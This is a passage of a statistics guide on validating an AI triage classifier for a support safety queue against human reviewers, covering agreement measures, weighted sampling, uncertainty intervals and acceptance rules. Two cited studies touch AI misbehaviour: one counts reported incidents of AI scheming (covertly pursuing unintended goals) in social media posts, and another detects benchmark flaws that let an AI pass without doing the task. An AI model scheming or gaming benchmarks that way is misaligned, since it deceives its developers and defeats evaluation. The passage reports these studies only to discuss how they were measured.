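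These tests measure how closely the AI agrees with the reviewers, which isn't always what matters for a safety queue. In the ten-conversation example, the AI's QWK is 0.95 with A, 0.95 with B and 0.92 with C, all higher than the QWK between any two reviewers, because the AI always chose the middle of the reviewers' labels. Replacing C with the AI would raise alpha from 0.86 to 0.94, yet C gave the adjudicated level on nine of the ten conversations and the AI on only seven.

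### Disagreement that adjudication can't settle

Reviewers sometimes disagree because one of them missed something, and sometimes because the conversation supports two readings. With a single reference label, both cases look the same, and the AI is marked wrong if it chose the other defensible reading.

Nakamura and colleagues found that AI systems and people tend to have trouble with the same texts. In the half of their studies where people agreed more, the models agreed with a held-out person on about 89% of texts when the other two people agreed, and on 66% when they disagreed. They argue that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence when a person and an AI differ. This is reasonable for texts with two defensible readings, but shared difficulty doesn't make the AI's answer right. Low human agreement also makes it easy for an AI to look as good as a person, especially if the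 reviewers had little training.

The company can ask the adjudicator to mark conversations where more than one level is defensible. It can then keep all their original labels and report the AI's results separately for clear and ambiguous conversations. It can also give a range instead of a single figure, as Nakamura and colleagues propose. In the ten-conversation example, all three reviewers put conversations 8 and 10 at level 2 or above but split on conversations 7 and 9. If both 7 and 9 are ambiguous, the share of conversations that need a person is between 20% and 40%.

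If one group of reviewers consistently reads certain conversations differently, perhaps because they know the slang, a majority vote will discard their labels whenever they are outnumbered. Omar and colleagues note that an AI can pass their test while disagreeing with a smaller group of reviewers, and suggest running the test within each group.

### "Cannot assess" answers

Reviewers and AI systems sometimes need to answer that they can't judge an item, for example because a transcript breaks off. Rao and Callison-Burch show how much the handling of these answers matters with an example in which a person and an AI judge whether 100 items meet a criterion:

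| Human | AI: met | AI: not met | AI: cannot assess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Not met | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

There are three common ways to score this table:

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items | Accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item if either rater gave this answer | 70 | 0.714 | 0.416 |
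| Recode it as "not met" | 100 | 0.700 | 0.394 |
| Keep it as a third class | 100 | 0.600 | 0.370 |

Dropping the items measures how well the AI does when both it and the person give a definite label. This leaves out the other 30 items, which are probably harder than average, so the company has to report the 70% coverage next to the accuracy. Recoding measures agreement on the final action, if the organisation actually treats "cannot assess" as "not met". Keeping a third class also tests whether the AI recognizes the items that a person couldn't judge, which it did for 10 of the 20.

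For the support queue, recoding "cannot assess" as level 0 would be dangerous, because nobody would look at a conversation that the AI couldn't read. If the company sends these conversations to a person within a day, it can recode them as level 2 to measure agreement on what happens to the customer. It should still count the "cannot assess" answers separately, because an AI that gives this answer for every difficult conversation would leave most of the work to the reviewers.

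## Choosing the sample and stating the uncertainty

If 5% of the queue needs an immediate response, a random sample of 200 conversations contains about 10 of these severe cases, which is too few to tell how well the AI finds them. The company could enrich the sample by including more severe conversations than a random draw would, but this changes kappa, MCC and macro-F1 even though the AI stays the same.

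### One AI at two prevalences

Suppose an AI flags severe conversations with a sensitivity (another name for recall) of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The company tests it on 2,000 conversations, once with half of them severe and once with 5%:

| | 50% severe | 5% severe |
|---|---|---|
| Severe and flagged | 800 | 80 |
| Severe and missed | 200 | 20 |
| Not severe but flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Not severe and not flagged | 950 | 1,805 |
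| Precision | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| κ | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| MCC | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Macro recall | 0.88 | 0.88 |

As in the prevalence paradox, the values are lower at 5% because more than half of the flags are false alarms. Only macro recall, also called balanced accuracy, stays the same, which is why *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for choosing between AI judges. But the company also needs to know how many false alarms to expect in its ordinary queue.

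### Weighting an enriched sample

The company can enrich its sample and still estimate results for the ordinary queue if it knows each conversation's chance of selection. It divides the queue into groups, called strata, using information it has for every conversation, such as the AI's label. It then draws a random sample from each stratum and weights each sampled conversation by 1 divided by its chance of selection. If the company reviews 200 of the 875 conversations in a stratum, each reviewed conversation has a weight of 875 / 200 = 4.375, because it represents 4.375 conversations in the queue.

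Suppose the queue holds 10,000 conversations, 500 of them severe, and the same AI flags 875. The company reviews 200 flagged and 200 unflagged conversations. A typical result would be:

| | Reviewed | Weight | Weighted count | True count in queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe and flagged | 91 | 4.375 | 398 | 400 |
| Not severe but flagged | 109 | 4.375 | 477 | 475 |
| Severe and missed | 2 | 45.625 | 91 | 100 |
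| Not severe and not flagged | 198 | 45.625 | 9,034 | 9,025 |

The usual formulas then apply to the weighted counts:

| | Unweighted | Weighted | Whole queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| κ | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| MCC | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

QWK works the same way, with the weights added up in each of the 16 cells of the escalation table.

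Weights can't represent conversations that had no chance of selection. If the company reviewed only flagged conversations, it would find no misses, and sensitivity would appear to be 100%. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) therefore tells researchers to review items that the AI didn't flag as well. Weighting also fails for severe conversations that staff pick from memory or write themselves, because these have no known chance of selection. They are useful for developing the prompt, but they don't belong in an estimate for the queue.

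Large weights make the result less certain. In the example, each of the two misses represents about 46 conversations. The estimated sensitivity would be 0.90 with one miss in the sample and 0.69 with four. There is about an 11% chance that the sample would contain no misses.

Reviewing many flagged conversations gives a good estimate of precision but does little to improve the estimate of sensitivity, which depends on finding the misses. The standard error of sensitivity, a measure of how much the estimate varies from sample to sample, is about 0.11 with this design. A simple random sample of 400 would lower it slightly, to 0.09, because it would include more unflagged conversations. Stratifying improves the sensitivity estimate when the company can tell where misses are likely. Suppose 80 of the 100 misses are among 925 conversations that the AI put at level 2, just below the flagging threshold.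 Splitting the 200 unflagged reviews evenly between level 2 and the lower levels would reduce the standard error to 0.08.

Simulations in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) show a larger gain from finer strata. The task was to find rare paragraphs about wages in records of a central bank's talks with firms. Compared with random sampling, drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten strata based on a language model's scores reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. Disagreement between AI systems can also define the strata. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) uses three language models to decide whether grant texts describe research, and groups the texts into six strata by the models' votes. It also includes all the texts for the 71 largest research grants and commitments, so that chance doesn't determine whether the largest amounts are included.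 In *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), labels from one batch help determine which items people label next.

### An example from transcript analysis

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) used a weighted sample to validate AI labels on a scale from 0 to 3. Agentic benchmarks test AI systems on tasks with many steps, and a transcript records each attempt. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanned transcripts for four kinds of benchmark flaw. A score of 0 meant no evidence of a flaw, 1 potential evidence, 2 a clear flaw, and 3 a clear flaw that affected whether the AI passed the task.

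They divided the transcripts by benchmark and by whether a scanner had flagged them with a score of 2 or more. The target was to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark for each flaw, though some strata had fewer. In total, people graded 742 transcripts:

| Flaw | Scanned | Reviewed | Graded 2 or 3 by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI could find the answer without doing the task | 1,081 | 333 | 62 |
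| Unclear answer format | 895 | 163 | 20 |
| The AI could pass by guessing | 256 | 79 | 19 |
| Broken tools | 895 | 167 | 10 |

The results, with 95% intervals in brackets, were:

| Flaw and scanner | Found in the sample | Weighted sensitivity | Weighted specificity | Weighted F1 | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer access, GPT-5.4 | 52 of 62 | 0.70 (0.58–0.84) | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.40 (0.31–0.49) |
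| Answer access, Sonnet 4.6 | 32 of 62 | 0.42 (0.33–0.53) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.57 (0.48–0.65) |
| Answer format, GPT-5.4 | 14 of 20 | 0.25 (0.13–0.51) | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.74 (0.65–0.82) |
| Answer format, Sonnet 4.6 | 12 of 20 | 0.45 (0.27–0.70) | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.49 (0.37–0.60) |
| Guessing, GPT-5.4 | 18 of 19 | 0.93 (0.80–1.00) | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.75 (0.61–0.85) |
| Guessing, Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 19 | 0.44 (0.29–0.64) | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.65 (0.50–0.78) |
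| Broken tools, GPT-5.4 | 9 of 10 | 0.74 (0.42–1.00) | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.33 (0.22–0.45) |
| Broken tools, Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 10 | 0.17 (0.00–0.46) | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.15 (0.00–0.32) |

Weighting lowered sensitivity in every row. The largest drop was for GPT-5.4 on answer format. It found 14 of the 20 flaws in the sample (70%), but its weighted sensitivity was only 25%. The published ratios imply that its six misses represent roughly 45 transcripts. Its QWK was 0.74, the second highest in the table. For both answer access and answer format, the scanner with the higher QWK had the lower sensitivity. The paper describes weighting the counts at the threshold of 2 but doesn't make clear whether QWK is weighted too, so the two columns may be based on different mixes of transcripts.

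The reviewers could see the scanners' output while grading the test transcripts, which may have drawn their grades towards it. On the earlier development transcripts, which they graded without seeing the output, QWK was lower in seven of the eight cases. For GPT-5.4 on answer format, it was 0.19. The two sets came from partly different benchmarks, so this comparison can't prove that seeing the output raised agreement, but results usually get worse on new data, and here most of them improved.

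### Intervals for QWK and F1

The company can calculate an interval for QWK with a bootstrap. It draws 200 conversations at random from its sample of 200, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It computes QWK for this new sample, repeats the process several thousand times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. If the sample is stratified, it draws separately within each stratum and keeps the sampling weights.

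When the company resamples a conversation, it has to keep the AI's label and all the reviewers' labels with it. The company can then recompute human-human agreement in the same draws and get an interval for the difference between that and the AI's agreement with reviewers. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer the bootstrap to large-sample formulas, such as those for MCC, but warn that resampling single decisions usually makes the interval too narrow, because one mistake can affect several decisions about the same item.

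The same problem arises when several conversations come from one user, so the company should draw users and keep each user's conversations together. Suppose the 200 conversations come from 50 users with four each, and the AI's errors on one user's conversations have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as large as it would be for unrelated conversations, so the 200 conversations provide about as much information as 105 unrelated ones.

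The second sample's QWK is 0.75, with an interval from 0.64 to 0.85 based on a large-sample approximation. The two urgent conversations that the AI put at level 0 account for 42% of the estimated variance. About one in seven bootstrap resamples leaves out both conversations, and QWK without them is 0.80.

Bootstrap intervals can be too narrow in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small evaluations and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. The usual normal interval for a proportion (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) should contain it 95% of the time, but with 100 items it did so only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time. For F1, they recommend a Bayesian interval, for which the analyst adds 1 to each of the four cells of the two-class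 table, uses the result to generate thousands of plausible tables, and computes F1 for each.

This method suits a four-cell table better than the company's escalation table. Adding 1 to each of the escalation table's 16 cells lowers QWK from 0.75 to 0.68 before the analyst generates any tables, because most of the added items are disagreements. The bootstrap is still the practical choice for QWK, as long as the company treats the interval's width as a minimum.

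### How many severe cases are enough

Recall in a random sample is a simple proportion, so the company can use the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues found reliable in small samples. For a share *r* of *n* severe cases, it is

[r + z²/(2n) ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. System C in the macro-F1 comparison found 6 of 8 self-harm conversations. Its recall is 75%, but the Wilson interval runs from 41% to 93%. The normal interval would run from 45% to 105%, which is impossible.

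The next table shows the interval for a recall of 75% with more self-harm conversations. The last column gives the size of the random sample needed to find that many when the prevalence is 4%:

| Found | 95% Wilson interval | Random sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 41% to 93% | 200 |
| 15 of 20 | 53% to 89% | 500 |
| 30 of 40 | 60% to 86% | 1,000 |
| 75 of 100 | 66% to 82% | 2,500 |
| 150 of 200 | 69% to 80% | 5,000 |

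The company can calculate the sample size from the margin of error *h* that it will accept. The number of severe cases needed is about z² × r(1 − r) / h², where r is the expected recall and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For an expected recall of 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62. A margin of 5 points needs about 246. If the company wants to show that recall is above 80% and the AI finds 90% of severe cases, the sample needs about 70 of them, because finding 63 of 70 gives an interval that starts at 81%.

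These numbers assume that every severe case has the same weight. In the earlier stratified example, the company reviewed 93 severe conversations, but they provide only about as much information on sensitivity as 14 equally weighted ones. A Wilson interval for 91 of 93 would be far too narrow and centered near the wrong value, so the company should use a bootstrap within strata.

Mohl and colleagues aimed for about 100 confirmed flaws per scanner and got between 10 and 62. At a prevalence of 10%, people would have had to screen about 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts to find 100 flaws.

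It takes fewer items to show that a problem is uncommon. If a problem affects a share *p* of items and reviewers catch a share *s* of those cases, the chance of finding none in *n* items is (1 − ps)ⁿ. With *p* at 5% and *s* at 80%, this chance drops below 5% at about 75 items. Mohl and colleagues use this calculation to decide how many transcripts they must check without finding a flaw to rule out a flaw rate above 5%. With a scanner that catches only half of the flaws, the number rises to about 120.

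### Keeping some data for the final test

The company will probably revise its prompt and definitions several times. If it uses the same conversations to choose between versions and to report the final QWK, the reported value will tend to be too high. Suppose it tries ten equally good prompts on 200 conversations, and each prompt's QWK has a standard error of 0.054, as in the second sample. If the errors in these estimates were unrelated, the highest QWK would be about 0.08 above the true value on average. In practice this overestimate would be smaller, because all ten prompts label the same conversations, but it would not disappear.

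Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that changing the wording of a prompt or the choice of model shifted their results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They warn against trying prompts until the desired result appears, which has become easy because labelling with language models is so cheap.

The company should therefore set aside a test sample at the start and leave it unscored until the prompt, the rubric, the model and the threshold for a flag are final. Each user's conversations should be either all in the test sample or all outside it. Mohl and colleagues froze their scanners before the final test and used artificial flaws only during development. If the company revises the prompt after seeing the test results, it needs new conversations for the next final test. It should also validate again if it changes the model,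 even with the same prompt, because models can interpret the same rubric differently, as Dubois and colleagues point out.

### Correcting the AI's totals

Once the company knows the AI's error rates, it can correct the totals that the AI reports. The AI in the worked example flags 8.75% of the queue, although only 5% of conversations are severe. If θ is the true share, the AI flags a share

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

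Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which here is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 5%. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges and add an interval that includes the uncertainty in the two error rates. In simulations with 200 human-labelled items, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the judge's raw total almost never did.

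The correction adjusts only the total, so it can't show which conversations the AI missed. When severe cases are rare, a small error in specificity can also change the corrected estimate substantially. If specificity were 94% instead of 95%, the same 8.75% would imply that 3.7% of conversations are severe.

Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from specificity, and the company needs many ordinary conversations to measure it. With 200 labels split evenly between severe and ordinary conversations, the margin of error for θ is about 5.5 percentage points. Under a rule from Lee and colleagues, the sample would have about 32 severe conversations and 168 ordinary ones, which reduces the margin to 4.3 points. But if people labelled 200 random conversations and the company ignored the AI, the margin would be 3.0 points. Lee and colleagues also found that none of the seven AI judges they tested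 was accurate enough to beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The correction is most useful when the company can apply the same error rates to later months without collecting new labels. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same even if the share of severe conversations changes. The assumption fails if severe conversations become harder to recognize, for example because users adopt new slang. The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct.

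If this assumption fails, the corrected figure can be less accurate than the raw one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used AI judges to compare two language models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler recommends checking whether sensitivity + specificity − 1 is well above zero and similar across the groups being compared. For the company, those groups might be months, languages or types of customer.

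Lee and colleagues extend the correction to more than two labels by using the full table of error rates. In a simulation with six review scores, 50 of 1,000 papers deserved the lowest score. The judge gave that score to 40 papers on average, and the corrected estimate was 54. To apply the correction to its four escalation levels, the company needs enough conversations at each reference level to estimate how often the AI gives them each label. If level 3 is too rare, the company can merge it with level 2 and estimate how many conversations need a person at all.

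## Combining the statistics into a decision

To decide whether to rely on the AI, the company needs to compare the AI's results for both labels with the same figures for its reviewers. The first column below repeats the results from the second sample. The other two are invented averages over the three reviewers.

| | AI and reference | AI and one reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Escalation levels** | | | |
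| QWK | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Under-escalated, of levels 1 to 3 | 31% | 36% | 29% |
| Over-escalated, of levels 0 to 2 | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| Level 3 found | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Level 3 given level 0 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| **Categories** | | | |
| MCC | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Recall, general | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Recall, privacy | 5 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
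| Recall, self-harm | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The last two columns are the ones to compare, because both measure agreement with a single reviewer. On escalation levels, the AI errs only slightly more often than a second reviewer would, but some of its errors are much larger. It gave level 0 to 2 of the 10 conversations that reviewers put at level 3, while no reviewer gave level 0 to a conversation that another put at level 3. On categories, the AI does much worse than the reviewers, mostly because it misses privacy and self-harm.

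Both agreement tables belong under this summary, with intervals for the main figures. The tables show which labels the AI gave to the conversations it missed, such as "general" for the five about self-harm.

### Why the two scores don't combine

Although QWK and MCC both have a maximum of 1, comparing the QWK of 0.75 directly with the MCC of 0.41, or averaging them, would be misleading because only QWK gives partial credit for near misses. The escalation labels that have a QWK of 0.75 would have an MCC of 0.59, so about half of the gap between 0.75 and 0.41 comes from the choice of statistic.

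An AI with a QWK of 0.41 and an MCC of 0.75 would also average 0.58, but it would need quite different repairs. QWK tends to rise with the number of levels in the scale, so the company could raise the average just by using a finer one.

Good results on both labels are also weaker evidence than they seem if the category largely determines the level. Suppose all 8 self-harm conversations belong at level 3 and all 12 privacy conversations at level 2. The 180 general conversations then include 130 at level 0, 40 at level 1, 8 at level 2 and 2 at level 3. A system that used only the correct category could assign level 0 to every general conversation, level 2 to every privacy conversation and level 3 to every self-harm conversation. Its QWK would be 0.68, even though it did not assess the urgency of any conversation.

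The company can check for this by looking at the levels within one category. If the AI can't separate the 50 general conversations that need some action from the 130 that don't, its QWK mostly reflects the topic. The company should also count the conversations where the AI got both labels right. The AI made 42 errors in level and 20 in category, so this number could range from 138 to 158, depending on how many conversations have both errors.

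### Four patterns and their likely causes

When agreement is good on levels but poor on categories, the AI probably recognizes urgency without identifying the subject. The company's AI shows this pattern to some extent. Under the assumption above, it must have given level 3 to at least one self-harm conversation that it labelled "general". Overlapping category definitions are a common cause, for example when a customer in distress also complains about leaked data. Here the prompt or the model is more likely at fault, because the company's reviewers reach an MCC of 0.78 with the same definitions.

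Good agreement on categories but poor agreement on urgency levels suggests that the AI identifies the subject correctly but sets the boundaries between levels in the wrong places. The company should first compare the AI's average level with the reviewers' average. If the AI's levels are consistently too high or too low, clearer examples at each boundary may be enough to fix the problem. Scattered errors suggest that the AI can't determine urgency from the text it receives.

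If both labels score poorly, a fault in the data is the easiest explanation to check. Sorting one spreadsheet column without the others would match labels with the wrong conversations and bring both statistics close to 0. Transcripts that break off before the customer explains the problem would also lower the scores for both labels. The next thing to check is agreement between the reviewers, because if that is low too, the written definitions need revising before anyone changes the model.

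Good results on both labels don't rule out a fault. The queue may consist mostly of easy conversations, or the AI may do well on everything except a rare category, as system B does in the comparison of macro-F1 and MCC.

### An example acceptance rule

The company should write down its acceptance rule before it scores the test sample. The rule below is only an illustration, and its numbers would have to come from the people who run the queue:

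| Requirement | Second sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finds at least 88 of 100 level 3 conversations | 6 of 10 | Sample too small to pass |
| Gives none of them level 0 | 2 at level 0 | Fail |
| QWK with single reviewers at most 0.05 below the reviewers' own | 0.72 against 0.83 | Fail |
| MCC with single reviewers at most 0.05 below the reviewers' own | 0.35 against 0.78 | Fail |
| Over-escalates at most 15% of levels 0 to 2 | 11% | Pass |

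An AI that breaks either of the first two requirements fails, regardless of its other results. If an AI finds 88 of 100, the lower end of the 95% interval for its recall is 80%. Even if it labels no level 3 conversations as level 0, some risk remains, because an AI that makes this error 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making no such errors in 100.

A hard limit is necessary because improvements elsewhere can outweigh these misses in any average. Suppose the company's AI corrected all its errors on the 170 conversations at reference levels 0 and 1 and changed nothing else. Its QWK would rise to 0.87, above the reviewers' 0.83, but two people who needed an immediate response would still not get one.

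The company may still be able to use an AI that fails the rule. If only the categories fail, it can use the AI's levels and have people assign the categories. If the AI breaks a hard limit, the company could still use it to move conversations up the queue, provided people read the rest as soon as they would have without it. Expected cost can help set the numbers for the requirements that aren't hard limits.

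Camuffo and colleagues advise against using language models to label individual cases when the consequences require human accountability, except in an advisory role under strict human oversight. They give hiring and clinical diagnosis as examples, and deciding whether someone at risk of self-harm gets a response is arguably similar.

### Fixed pass marks

The company's QWK of 0.75 is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* counts more than 92,000 citations of the scale but finds little support for it. Landis and Koch based the scale on their personal experience with Cohen's kappa and introduced it for two-by-two tables. It also does not account for the number of items, categories or raters. As *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* points out, Landis and Koch themselves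 said that the bands were arbitrary.

Other scales use the same adjectives differently. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* describes McHugh's stricter scale, on which 0.60 to 0.79 is only "moderate". The choice of weights can also change the adjective. The AI's escalation levels have an unweighted kappa of 0.59, which Landis and Koch would call "moderate", and a linear-weighted kappa of 0.67, which they would call "substantial".

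An adjective also hides the uncertainty in a result. In the example from Vanbelle and colleagues, the five obstetricians have a kappa of 0.45 with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.67, which includes values in the "fair", "moderate" and "substantial" bands. Kilem Gwet proposes reporting the probability that kappa falls in each band. For the company's QWK, this gives roughly 84% for "substantial" and 16% for "almost perfect". These probabilities account for sampling error, but the boundaries between bands are still arbitrary.

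A different weakness of the customary minimum QWK of 0.70 for essay scorers is that human scorers agree much more on some tasks than on others. Uto calculated human-human QWK for two public essay collections. On one question in the ASAP dataset, it was 0.85, and a scorer based on the language model BERT reached 0.76. The BERT scorer passes even though it agrees with the human scores less than the two people agree with each other. In ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, human-human QWK averaged 0.50. A system called MTAA averaged 0.685 on a different split of the same essays and would fail.

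### How high QWK can go

Human-human agreement is a better benchmark than a fixed number, but it isn't the highest QWK that an AI can reach. Uto derives two ceilings from classical test theory, which treats each rater's score as a true score plus a random error. Write σ_T² for the variance of the true scores and σ_e² for the variance of one rater's errors. The reliability of a single rater is

ρ₁ = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_e²)

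Averaging two raters' scores halves the error variance, so the reliability of their mean is

ρ_Y = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_e²/2)

An ideal AI would predict every true score exactly, but it would still disagree with the mean because the mean contains some error. Its correlation with the mean is σ_T / σ_Y, the ratio of the two standard deviations, which equals √ρ_Y. If the AI's scores also have the same average and spread as the mean, QWK is approximately equal to this correlation. The two ceilings are therefore

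Maximum QWK ≈ √ρ_Y

QWK of an AI as noisy as one human rater ≈ √(ρ₁ × ρ_Y)

Suppose two raters have a QWK of 0.70 with each other and use the scale in the same way. Then ρ₁ is about 0.70 and ρ_Y is about 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.15), or 0.82. The maximum QWK is about 0.91, and an AI as noisy as one rater would reach about 0.76. The AI's score would be 0.06 higher than the raters' agreement with each other, even though the AI is no more accurate than either rater.

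Uto checked the formula for the maximum QWK on simulated essays with scores from 0 to 10. When the noise level gave the simulated raters a QWK of 0.68 with each other, predicting the true scores exactly gave 0.89, close to the formula's 0.90. Across the eight ASAP questions, human-human QWK averaged 0.75, the human-like ceiling 0.81 and the maximum 0.93.

The formulas assume that the raters' errors are unrelated and equally large. If raters share a bias, averaging doesn't remove it, and Uto notes that the true ceiling may be lower. The formulas also apply to a mean or a sum, not to an adjudicated label, and Uto hasn't tested the approximation on very skewed scores or very short scales. The company's queue has both very skewed scores and a very short scale, so the company should use the ceilings only as a rough guide. With three reviewers and a human-human QWK of 0.83, the same reasoning gives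 a QWK of about 0.88 for an AI as noisy as one reviewer. The company's AI is well below that, at 0.75.

### When an AI beats human-human agreement

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X for evidence of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users don't intend. A language model rated 183,420 posts on a scale that goes up to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5, the threshold for a credible report. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

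The model was chosen using 52 posts scored by two expert reviewers. The consensus score was the mean of their two scores, unless those differed by more than two points, in which case the reviewers discussed the post. Nine language models then scored every post three times. The reviewers had a QWK of 0.70 with each other, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.77 against the consensus. The paper describes this as exceeding human-human agreement.

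Like the majority vote in Granqvist and colleagues' study, the consensus is less noisy than one person's scores, which favours the model. By Uto's formula, a third reviewer as noisy as the first two should reach about 0.76 against their mean score. The same reasoning puts the model's agreement with a single reviewer at about 0.71, almost the same as the two reviewers' 0.70 with each other. These figures are approximate, because the reviewers settled some scores by discussion and 52 posts is a small sample. They suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 scored the posts about as well as another reviewer would have. That is a good result, but it doesn't show that the model was better.

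Comparing each reviewer with the consensus mean would be just as misleading, because the reviewer's own score makes up half of it. With a human-human QWK of 0.70, each reviewer's QWK against the mean would be about 0.92.

Two other features of the study make 0.77 hard to interpret. Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose the best of nine models using the same 52 posts on which they reported its QWK, which tends to make the figure too high. Their incident count also depends on which posts score 5 or more, and the model gave that score to 895 posts, fewer than 1 in 200 of those it scored. QWK on a small sample chosen to include examples of each behaviour is weak evidence of how many of those 895 posts the reviewers would also have scored 5 or more. Precision and recall at that threshold would be more useful.

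The model's self-agreement was 0.98, the highest of the nine models; the lowest was 0.81. Its scores are therefore repeatable, but they may contain the same mistakes each time.

### The alternative annotator test

A fair comparison measures the AI and a person against the same people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* makes this comparison. For the company's categories, it would work like this:

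1. Leave out reviewer A. For each conversation, check how many of the other two gave the same label as the AI, and how many gave the same label as A.
2. Calculate the share of conversations on which the AI did at least as well as A, and the share on which A did at least as well as the AI. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the AI's share is significantly higher than A's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using an AI.
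4. Repeat this for B and C, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the reviewers.

The paper suggests an ε of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. It recommends at least three annotators, because with only two, the test just shows which of them the AI resembles more. Between 50 and 100 items are often enough.

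The test can be too easy when one label dominates. An AI that always answered "general" would tie with reviewer A on the conversations that A also labelled "general", about 90% of the total. It could lose only on the other 10%, so with an ε of 0.2 and 200 conversations it would pass without finding any self-harm cases. Similarly, in the paper's own data, people gave 89% of a set of summaries the top score for consistency, and the only model to pass on that quality also gave the top score far more often than the other models did. The paper proposes giving rare labels more weight to correct for this.

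The newer test by Omar and colleagues uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. If alpha between the company's reviewers is about 0.83, like their QWK, their disagreement is 0.17, and the default allowance is 10% of that, or about 0.02. Replacing one reviewer with the AI would lower the average pairwise QWK by about 0.07, from 0.83 to 0.76, so the AI would fail.

In simulations with 100 items, this test passed 88% of the AI systems that were more accurate than the simulated humans and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. On a set of images with known correct labels, it passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 less accurate ones. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because an AI that labels at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1.

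Neither test can detect errors that the AI shares with the reviewers, so the company still needs its hard limit on level 3, scored against carefully adjudicated labels.

The human benchmark has to come from independent labels. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (Camporese, Massacci and Gong, 2026) tested whether language models could replace one of four people who had labelled 263 comments about software security. The models' accuracy was above 75% but fell to about half that after correction for chance, and the researchers concluded that the models couldn't reliably replace a person. Their benchmark was the kappa between a human annotator and a reviewer who checked that annotator's labels. The reviewer could see those labels, which may have raised their agreement and made the benchmark too strict.

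### When to validate again

A validation applies only to the model, prompt, definitions and kind of conversation that were tested. A new model or prompt therefore needs a fresh test sample. A supplier may also update a model without changing its name, so the company should keep a fixed set of conversations and run them through the AI regularly. If the labels change more than they normally do between runs, the company should validate again. Changing the definitions of levels or categories also requires new human labels, because the existing ones follow the old definitions.

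Even if the AI stays the same, a new product, language or age group can bring in conversations unlike those in the sample. The company can watch for this by tracking how often the AI uses each label. If the AI normally gives level 3 to 5% of 10,000 conversations a month, random variation is only about 0.2 percentage points, so a month with 7% needs an explanation. The shares can also stay steady while the AI makes more errors, because extra misses and extra false alarms can cancel out. People therefore need to keep labelling a small random sample, including conversations that the AI left at level 0.

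A new validation should start immediately if a complaint or an injury reveals that the AI put a level 3 conversation at level 0, or if agreement drops sharply between samples. The company's MCC fell from 0.75 in the first sample to 0.41 in the second, a bigger difference than sampling error would usually produce. Before relying on either figure, the company should find out whether the queue, the AI or the reviewers changed.

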